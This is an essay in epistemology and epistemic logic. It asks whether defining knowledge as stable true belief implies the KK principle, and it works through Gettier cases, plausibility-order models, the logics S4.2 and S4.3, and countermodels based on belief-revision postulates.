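# Knowledge as stable true belief, and whether it implies knowing that one knows

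## Why a true belief might need stability to be knowledge

One of the oldest questions in epistemology, the study of knowledge, is what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. One family of answers takes knowledge to be stable true belief. A person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and no further truth she might learn would make her give up the belief. Together with some common assumptions about rational belief, this view implies that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it. Many epistemologists think that conclusion is false.

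Cases of luck show that a belief needs more than truth to be knowledge. A gambler dreams that a certain horse will win and wakes up convinced, and the horse wins. His belief was true, but hardly anyone would say that he knew. Epistemologists have long agreed on this, though it is harder to say what the gambler lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces the agreement from Plato through Bertrand Russell, who asked in 1912 whether we ever know anything or only sometimes hit on the truth by luck, to Keith Lehrer in 1990.

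### Tying beliefs down

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares two guides on the road to the town of Larisa. One knows the way. The other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says that both will lead their followers there. Meno objects that the man who knows will always find the way, while the man with the correct opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that the second man will find it for as long as he holds that opinion. So any difference between the guides lies in how long the opinion lasts.

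Socrates then compares true opinions to the statues of the sculptor Daedalus, which according to legend could move and would run away, so they were useful to an owner only when tied down. True opinions, he says, likewise "run away out of the human soul" until someone ties them down "with causal reasoning", which turns them into knowledge and makes them lasting. A stability theory defines knowledge by the permanence that this reasoning brings. That leaves open whether a true belief that lasts for some worse reason would also count as knowledge.

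The best-known account of the tie defines knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have good evidence for a true belief but still lack knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that almost all epistemologists agreed that he had refuted the definition. In a similar case that became standard, a teacher has excellent evidence that one of her students, Nogot, owns a Ford, and she concludes that someone in her class owns a Ford. Nogot has deceived her and does not own one. Another student, Havit, does, but the teacher has no idea of this. Her evidence was good, but her conclusion is true by luck.

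Lehrer and Paxson (1969), in *Knowledge*, traced the fault to a truth that the teacher has not come across, namely that Nogot does not own a Ford. If she learned it, her justification would collapse. They therefore defined most knowledge as *undefeated* justified true belief. In the version that Hauptli (2013), in his *Lecture Supplement* on the paper, sets out, a person knows h on the strength of other statements if and only if three conditions hold:

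1. h is true.
2. She believes h.
3. Some statement p completely justifies her in believing h, and no other statement defeats that justification.

On their first proposal, a statement q defeats the justification when q is true and p and q taken together no longer completely justify her in believing h. They soon narrowed this to truths that she is completely justified in believing to be false, because some truths would shake a belief that deserves to survive. (They also left room for "basic" knowledge, which rests on no other statement and so needs no such clause, but they took no stand on whether anyone has any.)

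A truth that would overturn a belief in this way is called a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains that some epistemologists use the word for something in the believer's own mind, such as a doubt that lowers her justification. In Lehrer and Paxson's sense, a defeater can be a fact she never hears of. The teacher lacks knowledge because Nogot has no Ford, even though she is still satisfied with her evidence.

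Hauptli reports an objection from the epistemologist Ralph Baergen that if "complete" justification means the highest possible degree, we rarely if ever reach it, and that a lower threshold would need its own argument. Logicians who took up the idea mostly avoided this difficulty by asking instead what the person would *believe* on learning q. They say little about how well justified she would then be in believing p.

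### Starting from belief

All the definitions so far are belief-first. They start with belief, which can be false, and add conditions until the result is knowledge. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, say that most formal work on knowledge takes this approach. The alternative is to start with knowledge and explain belief in terms of it, as a weaker state.

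The best-known defender of the alternative is the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson (2000) argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, like seeing or remembering that something is so. He accepts that whoever knows p also believes p, but denies that knowledge can be analysed as belief plus further conditions, each of which one could understand without already having the concept of knowledge. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) recalls that as a student he saw the search for such definitions as a degenerating research programme, in which philosophers kept adding clauses to deal with new counterexamples. He also disputes the usual history, on which philosophers from Plato to Gettier all defined knowledge as justified true belief. On his reading, Plato considered a definition of that kind but never endorsed it. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*,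 rejects another common assumption, that the search for necessary and sufficient conditions began with Gettier's paper.

Whether philosophers hold a belief-first account of knowledge does not determine whether they accept that knowers know that they know. John Cook Wilson, who held Williamson's Oxford chair from 1889 to 1915, refused to define knowledge at all, yet Williamson quotes him as holding that awareness of knowing is contained in the knowing itself. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman do give a belief-first account, on which knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. But on their account, a person may know something while having no way to find out that the process behind her belief was reliable. So if a belief-first account implies that knowers know that they know, the condition it adds to true belief must be responsible, and here that condition is stability.

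### Knowing that one knows

The principle at issue has a standard name and a standard notation. Write Kp for "she knows that p". The KK principle, also called positive introspection for knowledge, is

Kp → KKp

or in words: whoever knows p knows that she knows p. If Ana knows that her train leaves at nine, then she also knows that she knows it. Asked whether she knows the time or is only guessing, she could answer correctly, and her answer would itself express knowledge.

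Negative introspection for knowledge is the corresponding principle for ignorance:

¬Kp → K¬Kp

Negative introspection is the principle that whoever does not know p knows that she does not know it. It often holds, but it fails when someone wrongly thinks that she knows something. Ana knows that she does not know how many passengers will be on her train. But suppose the railway has moved the train from 9:00 to 8:50 and she has not heard. She still believes that it leaves at 9:00, and she thinks she knows this, so she is unaware that she does not. Robert Stalnaker generalizes the point in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, where he argues that someone with a false belief could not know that she fails to know it unless her beliefs were inconsistent. Baltag and colleagues report that essentially all philosophers reject negative introspection.

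The logician Jaakko Hintikka adopted the KK principle but rejected negative introspection in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes as the foundational text of the logic of knowledge. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), he read Kp broadly, as "she could come to know p on the basis of what she now knows". On that reading, the KK principle can be true even if most people never consider whether they know something, such as what time the train leaves.

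Hintikka defended the KK principle with an early form of the stability idea. His 1962 discussion is hard to follow, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs it using a clarification he published in 1970. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once a person has it, no further inquiry can give her a reason to stop believing p. Suppose that knowledge requires conclusive evidence, and that Ana's evidence for p leaves open the possibility that she does not know p. Then further inquiry could, in principle, reveal that she does not know p, which would give her a reason to stop believing it, since one should not believe what one does not know. So her evidence is not conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out the possibility that she does not know p, and this puts her in a position to know that she knows it.

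Two steps in Hintikka's argument are open to question. The first is the premise that people should not believe what they do not know. Many people believe and say that it will rain tomorrow without claiming to know it. The premise is plausible only for beliefs so confident that the believer cannot tell them apart from knowledge. The second is the move from what the evidence leaves open to what inquiry could reveal. Inquiry can reveal only what is true, so if Ana knows p, it can never reveal to her that she does not, however much her evidence leaves open. Hintikka's conclusion requires evidence that would withstand every possibility it fails to exclude, which is a much stronger requirement than withstanding every truth. Lehrer and Paxson count only true statements as possible defeaters, so his argument does not carry over to their kind of theory.

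The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hintikka thought the principle held for a strong, idealised concept of knowledge, common among philosophers and perhaps far from everyday usage. To the objection that small children and animals know things without having any idea of knowledge, he could therefore reply that they know in the everyday sense. But he did not recommend the strong concept, because he thought that it set unrealistically high standards and that conclusive evidence would end discussions that philosophers and scientists ought to continue.

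### Belief as a ranking of possible worlds

To see whether stability against truths alone is enough for the KK principle, we need a precise account of what an agent would believe on learning something. Logicians use possible worlds for this. A possible world is a way things might be, complete at least in the details that matter to the example. The agent's plausibility order ranks these worlds by how plausible she finds them. She believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds.

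The teacher from the Ford case is a good example, with four worlds ordered by plausibility. World 3 is the actual world, but she does not know that.

| World | Who in the class owns a Ford | Did Nogot say that he owns one? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most plausible) | Nogot | Yes |
| 2 | Nobody | Yes, and he lied |
| 3 (actual) | Havit | Yes, and he lied |
| 4 (least plausible) | Nobody | No, she misremembers |

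World 1 comes first in her order, so she believes what is true there: that Nogot owns a Ford, that someone in the class owns a Ford, and that Nogot said he owned one. In world 3, the first belief is false and the other two are true.

Now suppose that she learns q. She sets aside the worlds in which q is false and keeps the others in their old order. Her conditional belief given q is whatever holds in the most plausible of the remaining worlds, and B^q p means that she would believe p on learning q. (Here p is about the situation before she learned anything, which matters when p concerns her own state of mind.) If she learns that Nogot does not own a Ford, world 1 drops out and world 2 becomes the most plausible. Learning this truth would therefore lead her to believe falsely that nobody in the class owns a Ford.

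With this in hand the stability definition takes one line. An agent knows p if and only if, for every truth q, she believes p on learning q:

Kp if and only if B^q p for every true q.

The formula has no separate clause for belief or truth, because both follow from it. To see that belief follows, let q be something trivially true, such as that it is either raining or not raining. Learning q rules out no worlds, so if she believes p on learning q, she believes p already. Truth follows because if p were false, "not p" would be true, and on learning that she would stop believing p.

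The teacher's belief that someone in the class owns a Ford is true, but it isn't knowledge under this definition because learning the truth about Nogot would overturn it. This is the verdict that Gettier's readers wanted. Her belief that Nogot said he owned a Ford does count as knowledge. No truth she learns can rule out world 3, because it is the actual world. The most plausible world left is therefore always 1, 2 or 3, and Nogot said it in all three.

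Baltag and colleagues call this notion a simplified and idealised version of Lehrer's, and it counts some unjustified beliefs as knowledge. Suppose the gambler's dream has convinced him so thoroughly that he ranks every world in which the horse loses below every world in which it wins. He will keep his belief even if he learns that the horse is lame, or that he has had a dozen such dreams and lost money on all of them. If the horse wins, then by the formula he knew it would, because no truth would have changed his mind. Lehrer and Paxson can exclude him because he never had complete justification, and Plato can because no reasoning tied his opinion down, but the formula alone cannot. Baltag and colleagues write of "undefeated (justified) true belief", and I think they are right to put "justified" in brackets, because the definition is credible only for an agent whose ranking is already based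 on her evidence.

Other philosophers worry that the condition excludes too much. Hans Rott's *Unstable Knowledge, Unstable Belief* gives an example meant to show that knowledge need not be stable at all. In *Epistemic stability*, Das (2016) defends the weaker requirement that a person who knows something could not *easily* have lost her belief in it to misleading evidence. She can then have knowledge even if a defeater exists, as long as she was unlikely to encounter it, whereas the formula allows no defeaters.

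Williamson objects to the KK principle on the grounds that our powers of discrimination are limited. A person can pass from knowing to not knowing by steps too small for her to notice, and near the boundary, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, she may know something without being in a position to know that she knows it. If the principle were derived from the definition of knowledge as stable true belief and premises about belief, anyone persuaded by Williamson would have to say which premise is false or give up the definition.

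Hintikka gave an earlier formal proof, in 1962, that knowing implies knowing that one knows. According to Iseda's *The KK Thesis and Skepticism*, Roderick Chisholm objected in 1963 that the proof was circular because its axioms already presupposed this principle. The right-hand side of the stability definition does not contain K, the symbol for knowledge, so a proof from that definition does not start by assuming the principle.

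## How the definition produces its logic

Applying the stability definition directly requires checking, for every truth the agent might learn, whether she would still believe p. The plausibility order makes this unnecessary, because whether she knows p depends only on the worlds that are at least as plausible as the actual one. The KK principle follows from this in a few lines.

One agent ranks finitely many worlds by plausibility. Every world is at least as plausible as itself. The ranking is *transitive*, meaning that if u is at least as plausible as v, and v is at least as plausible as w, then u is at least as plausible as w. She can also compare any two worlds, though she may find them equally plausible. Because there are finitely many worlds, any non-empty set of them has at least one most plausible member.

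It helps to picture the worlds in a stack, with the more plausible ones higher up and equally plausible ones on the same level. "At or above w" then means "at least as plausible as w". (The literature has no fixed convention here. Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, puts the most plausible worlds at the bottom, while van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, put them at the top.)

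The order is the same in every world, so she has the same beliefs, and would revise them in the same way, whichever world is actual. She is therefore never wrong about what she believes. Some logicians, such as Demey (2018) in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, let the order vary from world to world, and in such models people can be mistaken about their own beliefs.

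### From every truth to a single stack of worlds

The theorem that makes the definition usable is this:

She knows p at world w if and only if p is true in every world at or above w.

Suppose p is true in every world at or above w, and let q be anything true at w. When she learns q, she keeps only the worlds in which q is true. World w is one of them, so the most plausible worlds she keeps are at least as plausible as w. They therefore lie at or above w, and p is true in all of them, so she believes p on learning q. This holds for any q true at w, so she knows p.

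For the converse, suppose that p is false in some world v at or above w. Let her learn "w or v", the proposition that is true in those two worlds and nowhere else. It is true at w, so it counts as a truth she might learn there. If v is more plausible than w, she will now believe that v is the actual world, and so that p is false. If the two are equally plausible, she will have no view about which is actual, and since p is false in one of them, she will not believe p. Either way a truth has cost her the belief, so she did not know p. (If v is w itself, p is simply false.)

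The first half of the proof assumes that she can compare any two worlds. Without this assumption, the most plausible q-worlds might be ones that she can't compare with w, in which case p might not hold there. The converse requires that she can learn "w or v". Van Benthem and Smets ensure this in a similar example by giving each world a label, a sentence that is true only in that world.

Pacuit states the same equivalence, using sentences of a formal language instead of sets of worlds. Van Benthem and Smets instead begin by defining a kind of belief in terms of the worlds at or above the actual one. They then observe that such a belief is stable under new true information, at least when it concerns plain facts that the learning doesn't alter.

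The theorem can also be put in terms of entrenchment, which is how firmly she holds a belief, measured by how far down the stack one must go to find a world where it is false. Since she can compare all the worlds, p is true in every world at or above w exactly when every world where p is false lies below w. So she knows p if it is entrenched enough that every world where it is false lies below the actual world. The less plausible she finds the actual world, the more firmly she must hold a belief for it to be knowledge. Everything she believes is knowledge if the actual world is at the top of the stack, but she knows only what is true in every world if it is at the bottom.

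### Why whoever knows also knows that she knows

The theorem confirms at once that knowledge implies truth, because w is at or above itself.

To prove the KK principle, suppose she knows p at w, and let v be any world at or above w. Every world at or above v is also at or above w, because the order is transitive. So p is true in every world at or above v, and she knows p at v. Since v was arbitrary, "she knows p" is true in every world at or above w. By the theorem, applied to the proposition that she knows p, she knows at w that she knows p.

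The proof can also be put in terms of what she might learn. Suppose she knew p at w without knowing that she knew it. Then some truth could make her stop believing that she had known p. This requires a world v, at or above w, in which she does not know p. She fails to know p at v only if p is false in some world u at or above v. Then u is also at or above w, so learning "w or u" would make her stop believing p, which contradicts her knowing p at w. So if some truth could make her doubt that she knows p, some truth could also make her doubt p.

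Hintikka's argument for the KK principle required evidence that holds up under every possibility it fails to exclude. The stability definition mentions only truths, but it still yields the principle because a true disjunction can have a false half. Suppose Ana's train leaves at nine. Then it is true that either it leaves at nine or the railway has moved it to 8:50 without telling anyone. On learning only this, she keeps her belief that it leaves at nine if she finds the secret change less plausible. The definition covers every such disjunction, so the actual world is compared with each of the others. A belief that survives them all is true in every world that she finds at least as plausible as the actual one.

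Pacuit explains that in models where knowing p means that p is true in all the worlds accessible from the actual one, the KK principle holds if accessibility is transitive. Here the accessible worlds are those at or above the actual world in plausibility, and this relation is transitive. Williamson's argument from unnoticeably small steps needs an accessibility relation that is not transitive. To apply it to stable true belief, he would have to show that small differences also make an agent's comparisons of plausibility non-transitive, or else reject the definition.

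One more principle completes the logic S4. If she knows p, and knows that if p then q, then she knows q, because both are true in every world at or above w, and so q is too. She also knows every logical truth, however complicated, because logical truths are true in all these worlds, but no real person knows them all. Pacuit reports that this assumption, known as logical omniscience, has drawn more criticism than any other in the subject, and every model of this general type includes it.

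Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, also admit that people mostly cannot introspect on what they know in the way such models require. They defend the idealisation for particular purposes. For example, a general is safer if he assumes that his enemy has drawn every available conclusion, but he would be unwise to assume the same about his allies or himself.

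### What sort of belief this is

If t is one of the most plausible worlds, the worlds at least as plausible as t are just the most plausible ones. Those worlds also determine what she believes, so at t she knows all and only the things she believes. Several connections between knowledge and belief follow from this.

The simplest is that whoever believes p believes that she knows p:

Bp → BKp

If she believes p, then she knows p in each of the most plausible worlds, so she believes that she knows p. Conversely, if she believes that she knows p, she believes p, because knowledge implies truth.

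Belief also turns out to be the same as not knowing that one does not know:

Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp

From left to right, suppose she believes p. Then she knows p in the most plausible worlds, which are always at or above the actual one. So she knows p in some world at or above the actual one, and therefore can't know that she doesn't know p. From right to left, suppose she does not know that she doesn't know p. Then she knows p in some world v at or above the actual one, so p is true in every world at or above v. These include the most plausible worlds, so she believes p.

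Negating both sides gives a more natural reading, which is that she knows she does not know p exactly when she does not believe p. Ana has no belief that there are 212 passengers on her train, so she knows that she does not know this. If she does believe something, she can never know that her belief is not knowledge.

The everyday belief that it will rain, held without any claim to know it, does not behave like this. Baltag and colleagues call the stronger attitude *full belief* and describe it as subjective certainty, meaning that the believer can't tell it apart from knowledge from the inside. Hintikka needed a premise to similar effect, but in the plausibility model it follows from taking belief to be truth in all the most plausible worlds and knowledge to be stable belief. This also means the derivation applies only to people's full beliefs. It leaves open whether someone who merely thinks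 that it will rain, and is right, would know that she knew anything about it.

### Nogot and Havit

*Defeasibility and gettierization* dates Lehrer's story of the Ford to 1965. His version is set in an office, with an office worker in place of the teacher. Three worlds are enough to model the office worker. In the most plausible world Nogot owns a Ford, in the next nobody does, and in the least plausible Havit does. The proposition to track is "someone in the office owns a Ford".

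| Actual world | Is it true? | Does she believe it? | Does she know it? | Does she believe that she knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogot owns a Ford | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody does | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Havit owns a Ford | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If Havit is the one with the Ford, all three worlds are at or above the actual one, and in the middle world nobody owns a Ford. So by the theorem she doesn't know that someone does. The truth that defeats her belief is "either nobody owns a Ford or Havit does", the disjunction we get by following the proof. In this small model it is equivalent to "Nogot does not own a Ford", the fact that Lehrer and Paxson blamed.

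Van Benthem and Smets use the same arrangement of three worlds, without the story, in an example they call "Misleading with the truth". A proposition is true in the most plausible world, false in the next and true in the least plausible. Someone in the least plausible world who believes it has, in their words, "a correct belief for a wrong reason". They add that philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have come across such cases independently.

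The verdict depends on how she ranks worlds she doesn't believe to be actual. Suppose she found it more plausible that Havit owns a Ford than that nobody does. Her beliefs would be the same as before, including her belief that Nogot owns one. But in the world where Havit owns the Ford, she would now count as knowing that someone in the office does, because the only other world ranked at least as high would be the Nogot world, where someone also owns a Ford. If she learned that Nogot had deceived her, she would believe that Havit owns one instead.

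Whether this is the right result depends on why she ranks the worlds that way. If she has often seen Havit with a Ford key, she has a second good reason to believe that someone owns a Ford, and it is reasonable to say she knows it. If she has no evidence about Havit and the ranking is a whim, she is right by luck, as before, and the definition wrongly counts her belief as knowledge. This is the gambler's problem again, but nothing in her ordinary beliefs would reveal it.

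The example also shows that plain beliefs do not determine knowledge. Two people in the same world can have exactly the same plain beliefs, yet one can know something the other doesn't because their conditional beliefs differ, so they would respond differently to a surprise. Knowledge does determine belief, since Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp lets one work out what a person believes from facts about what she knows. The definition therefore starts from belief but produces a kind of knowledge from which one could define belief, as a philosopher who starts from knowledge would want to do.

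### The same answer in every world

The last column of the table is "Yes" in every row because in the most plausible world she does know that someone owns a Ford, so she believes that she knows it whichever world is actual. When Havit owns the Ford, she does not know that someone owns one, and she also does not know that she doesn't know it, so negative introspection fails.

Negative introspection fails for every belief that is not knowledge. If an agent believes p without knowing it, then by Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp she does not know that she does not know it. Negative introspection would hold only if she knew everything she believed. Baltag and colleagues describe such an agent as one who knows whatever she believes she knows, a consequence called Voorbraak's paradox. This conflicts with the common experience of meeting people who are sure they know things and are wrong.

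Negative introspection would require all the worlds in the stack to be equally plausible. If one world ranked below another, some proposition would be true in all the most plausible worlds and false in the lower one. If the lower world were actual, she would believe this proposition falsely and would not know that she did not know it.

So the KK principle does not give her, or anyone else, a way to tell knowledge from mistakes by reflection. If she asks herself whether she knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, she will answer yes in all three worlds. She has the same beliefs in each, would revise them in the same way, and is equally sure of her answer. Her answer is itself knowledge if Nogot owns the Ford and a false belief if he does not. The principle is easier to accept than one that provided such a test, because it requires no special insight into one's own mind beyond knowing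 what one believes.

### S4.3 and its neighbours

Baltag and colleagues report that Stalnaker, in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), obtained the logic S4.3 for this kind of knowledge. S4.3 contains S4, so it contains the KK principle, and it adds an axiom that one can write as

K(Kp → Kq) ∨ K(Kq → Kp)

In words, for any two propositions, either she knows that if she knows the first then she knows the second, or she knows that if she knows the second then she knows the first.

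This is because one of the two propositions, say q, is at least as entrenched for her as the other, p. She knows a proposition when its entrenchment reaches past the actual world, so in any world where she knows p, she also knows q. "If she knows p, then she knows q" is therefore true in every world, and she knows it.

This axiom is stronger than it looks. Let p be that someone in the office owns a Ford and q that the café downstairs opens at eight. Although the two are unrelated, if she holds her belief about the café more firmly, she must know that *if she knows about the Ford, she knows about the café*. But a person might well have never compared these beliefs, and so have no opinion on which she would give up first, which is different from holding them equally firmly. The axiom follows from the assumption that all her beliefs lie on a single scale of firmness.

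The principles that separate S4.3 from the logics around it are easiest to read in terms of belief, with Bp standing for ¬K¬Kp:

| Logic | What it adds to S4 | What this means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | Nothing | Knowledge implies truth, she knows what follows from what she knows, and the KK principle holds |
| S4.2 | ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p | She never believes both p and not-p |
| S4.3 | K(Kp → Kq) ∨ K(Kq → Kp) | She holds one of any two propositions at least as firmly as the other |
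| S5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | She knows everything she believes |

Each logic contains the ones above it. An example with four worlds separates S4.2 from S4.3. There is a bottom world w, a top world t, and between them two worlds u and v that she cannot compare. As in the theorem, she knows a proposition at a world exactly when it is true at that world and every world above it. If p is false only at u and q is false only at v, then at v she knows p but not q, and at u she knows q but not p. At w she therefore knows neither conditional, so the S4.3 axiom fails. The S4.2 principle still holds, because t is at or above every world and p cannot be both true and false at t.

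Now suppose w is the actual world and she learns that t is not. This leaves u and v at the top, with p true in one and false in the other. By the formula Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp, she would now believe both p and not-p, so S4.2 has failed too. *A Topological Approach to Full Belief* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2018) addresses this difficulty in a more general setting. Its models replace the plausibility order with a collection of possible pieces of evidence, and a person knows p if some true piece of evidence entails it. When someone learns a new truth, the models that gave S4.2 can lose the structure that keeps beliefs consistent. When the paper allows only models that keep this structure whatever the person learns, the logic of knowledge becomes S4.3. Keeping full belief consistent through learning is therefore a reason to want S4.3 that doesn't depend on cases about Fords and cafés.

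S5 comes from a different change to the definition, which requires knowledge to survive learning *any* proposition, true or false. The office worker would then know p only if p were true in every world in her model, since otherwise learning "not p" would overturn it. Pacuit uses K for this notion, which he calls hard information, and it satisfies negative introspection as well as the KK principle. Nobody owns a Ford in one of her three worlds, so she does not have hard information in any of them that someone owns one. When Nogot does own a Ford, she has stable true belief that someone does, but the false information that Nogot doesn't would make her give it up. Knowledge that only has to survive learning truths still satisfies the KK principle, but not negative introspection.

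Many logicians reserve "knowledge" for the S5 notion, so stable true belief often appears under another name. Baltag and Smets, in *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008, reprinted 2016), call it *safe belief* and present it as a version of Lehrer's indefeasible knowledge. Others call it defeasible knowledge. Both names describe the same condition, because no truth would defeat the belief but a falsehood might. Pacuit prefers "robust belief", since Williamson already uses "safety" for something else.

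Someone who thinks of the S5 notion as knowledge will read the theorem as an uncontroversial result about an unusually resilient form of belief. The theorem bears on the dispute over the KK principle only if knowledge is stable true belief. Stalnaker argued against that definition because it yields S4.3. He held that the correct logic of knowledge is S4.2, which is weaker.

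## Which assumptions about rational belief carry the result

The proof of the KK principle relies on two features of the plausibility order. The order is the same in every world, so the agent cannot be wrong about how she would revise her beliefs, and it ranks every pair of worlds. If either feature is missing, someone can hold a stable true belief without knowing that she knows it. Stalnaker's preferred logic, S4.2, doesn't require the order to rank every pair of worlds and still contains the KK principle, but he assumed the principle as an axiom.

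### If knowledge were only true belief

Suppose that knowledge were just true belief, so that Kp meant "p, and she believes p". The KK principle would then follow from two assumptions about belief. Whoever believes p believes that she believes it, and whoever believes two things believes their conjunction. The argument takes three lines:

1. If she knows p, then p is true and she believes p.
2. She therefore also believes that she believes p, and so she believes the conjunction "p, and I believe p", which on this theory amounts to "I know p".
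3. By line 1 that conjunction is true. So she truly believes that she knows p, which means that she knows it.

Klein, Roy and Gratzl use this derivation as a step in a longer proof in *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection*. It works because if p is true and she believes it, then "p, and she believes p" is also true, with no further assumption. The gambler who dreamt of the winning horse would know that it was going to win, and would know that he knew, as long as he noticed that he was convinced.

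Stability doesn't carry over so easily from a person's belief in p to her belief that she knows p. Having a stable true belief in p means having many conditional beliefs, one for each truth she might learn. To know that she knows p, she must believe that she has all of these conditional beliefs, and no truth she might learn may shake that belief either. Being right about her current beliefs doesn't guarantee this.

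### An agent who misjudges her own reactions

Ana believes that her train leaves at nine. The departure board at the station normally works. If it has gone blank, there may have been a power cut, which would not affect the trains, or the railway may have moved her train to 8:50 and be resetting the board. Ana may also be calmer or more anxious than she thinks. Four worlds are enough:

| World | Departure board | Train leaves at | Ana is | Her order if this world is actual, most plausible first |
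|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | Working | 9:00 | Calm | t, d, b, c |
| d | Blank, power cut | 9:00 | Anxious | t, c, d, b |
| b | Blank, power cut | 9:00 | Calm | t, d, b, c |
| c | Blank, train moved | 8:50 | Calm | t, d, b, c |

World t comes first in every row, so her plain beliefs are the same whichever world is actual. She believes that the board is working, that the train leaves at nine and that she is calm. Her temperament would affect her beliefs only if she heard that the board was blank. She would then conclude that there was a power cut if she is calm, or that the train had been moved if she is anxious.

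Let b be the actual world. In b, the worlds she ranks at or above b are t, d and b. The train leaves at nine in all three, so she knows that it leaves at nine. In d she would not know this, because there she ranks c above d, and hearing that the board was blank would make her believe that the train leaves at 8:50.

Now somebody at b tells her that there has been a power cut. That leaves d and b, and she finds d more plausible. She still believes that the train leaves at nine, but she now also believes that she is the anxious kind, who would have dropped this belief on hearing only that the board was blank. So she thinks that she did not know when her train left. She knew p without knowing that she knew it, because learning a truth made her give up her belief that she knew p, while no truth could have made her give up her belief in p itself.

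Her plain beliefs are not the problem. They are consistent, she knows what she does and doesn't believe, and she believes that she knows whatever she believes. Before the news, she believed that she was calm, so she was even right about how she would react. But she could lose that belief by learning a truth, so it was not knowledge.

The missing assumption is that she knows her conditional beliefs:

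B^q p → KB^q p

In words, if she would believe p on learning q, then she knows that she would. With this assumption the KK principle holds even if her order varies from world to world, provided that in each world she can compare any two worlds. Suppose she knows p at w. Let v be any world at or above w in her order at w, and let u be any world at or above v in her order at v. Then u must also be at or above v in her order at w. Otherwise, on learning "u or v" at w, she would believe that v was actual. By the assumption, she would know this at w, so it would also be true at v, and u could not be at or above v in her order there. So u is at or above w in her order at w, and p is true at u. Since this holds for every such u, she knows p at v. Since that holds for every such v, she knows at w that she knows p.

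Baltag and colleagues call this assumption strong positive introspection, and it holds in all the models of *A Topological Approach to Full Belief*. The KK principle also holds in those models, although the corresponding principle for what she would *not* believe fails. So she needs to know which beliefs she would have, but she can be unsure which she would lack. Even this is demanding, because people can usually tell whether they believe that a train leaves at nine, but often find out how they react to a blank departure board only when they see one. With a language model, one can ask it to predict its answer to a piece of news, then give it the news and compare its actual answer with the prediction.

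### Worlds that she cannot compare

In the other countermodel, the agent knows everything about her own dispositions. Ana is expecting a parcel, and p is the proposition that it will arrive today. The parcel is in a van that is running normally in world w, in a van that has broken down in world u, and with a bicycle courier in world v. It arrives today in w and v but not in u. Ana finds w more plausible than u but has no opinion on how v compares with either. Her plausibility order is the same in all three worlds.

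When some worlds are incomparable, the natural rule is that she believes whatever is true in every world that no other world beats. Here w and v are unbeaten, so she believes that the parcel will arrive today.

Suppose w is the actual world. No truth she learns can rule out w, and w beats u, so only w and v can be unbeaten. The parcel arrives in both. She would therefore keep her belief that the parcel will arrive today on learning any truth, so by the stability definition she knows it.

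Suppose instead that v is actual, and she learns that the parcel is not in a working van. This leaves u and v, and neither beats the other, so she no longer believes that the parcel will arrive today. She therefore does not know p in v. But when w is actual, she has not ruled out v, so she does not even believe that she knows p, and the KK principle fails. Her belief in p is also not a full belief.

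The example depends on her being *unable to compare* the bicycle with the van, rather than finding them equally plausible. If v were as plausible as u, then w, which is more plausible than u, would also be more plausible than v. She would then start out believing that the parcel was in a working van, and v would not undermine that belief.

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM (named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson), excludes such agents by the last of its eight postulates. Baltag and colleagues write it in terms of conditional belief and call it Rational Monotonicity:

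B^q(r → s) ∧ ¬B^q¬r → B^(q∧r) s

The assumption is easier to follow when q is trivial. It then says that if someone believes s and has not ruled out r, learning r should not make her give up her belief in s. But Ana had not ruled out that the parcel was somewhere other than a working van, and learning that it was made her give up her belief that it would arrive.

For an agent whose order is the same in every world, and who may learn any proposition, the KK principle holds if and only if this postulate does. Both fail whenever her order contains a world w that beats a world u, and a world v that she can compare with neither. Rational Monotonicity fails as it did for the parcel. The counterexample to the KK principle is the proposition p that is false at u and true everywhere else. She knows p at w, because u can never be unbeaten while w remains. She does not know p at v, because learning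 "u or v" would leave her undecided. Learning "w or v" at w would therefore stop her from believing that she knows p, so at w she does not know that she knows it. If her order contains no three such worlds, worlds that she cannot compare behave as if they were tied, and the proof for a single ranking applies.

*Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2018) bears on whether it is reasonable to require a single ranking. It derives the order from the agent's evidence, which may come from unreliable sources that contradict each other. Each piece of evidence is a set of worlds. One world is at least as plausible as another if every piece of evidence that includes the second also includes the first.

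Suppose the shop tells Ana that the parcel went by van (w or u), the driver texts that he is on the road with it (w), and a neighbour says that it went by bicycle (v). Every piece of evidence that includes u also includes w, but the driver's text includes w without u, so w ranks above u. The neighbour's evidence includes only v, and the other two pieces leave v out, so v is not comparable with either w or u. This is the order in the countermodel. Ana has conflicting witnesses and no view about which of them to trust, but the postulate requires her to have such a view or to treat the witnesses as though she had one. It seems strange for rationality alone to require this.

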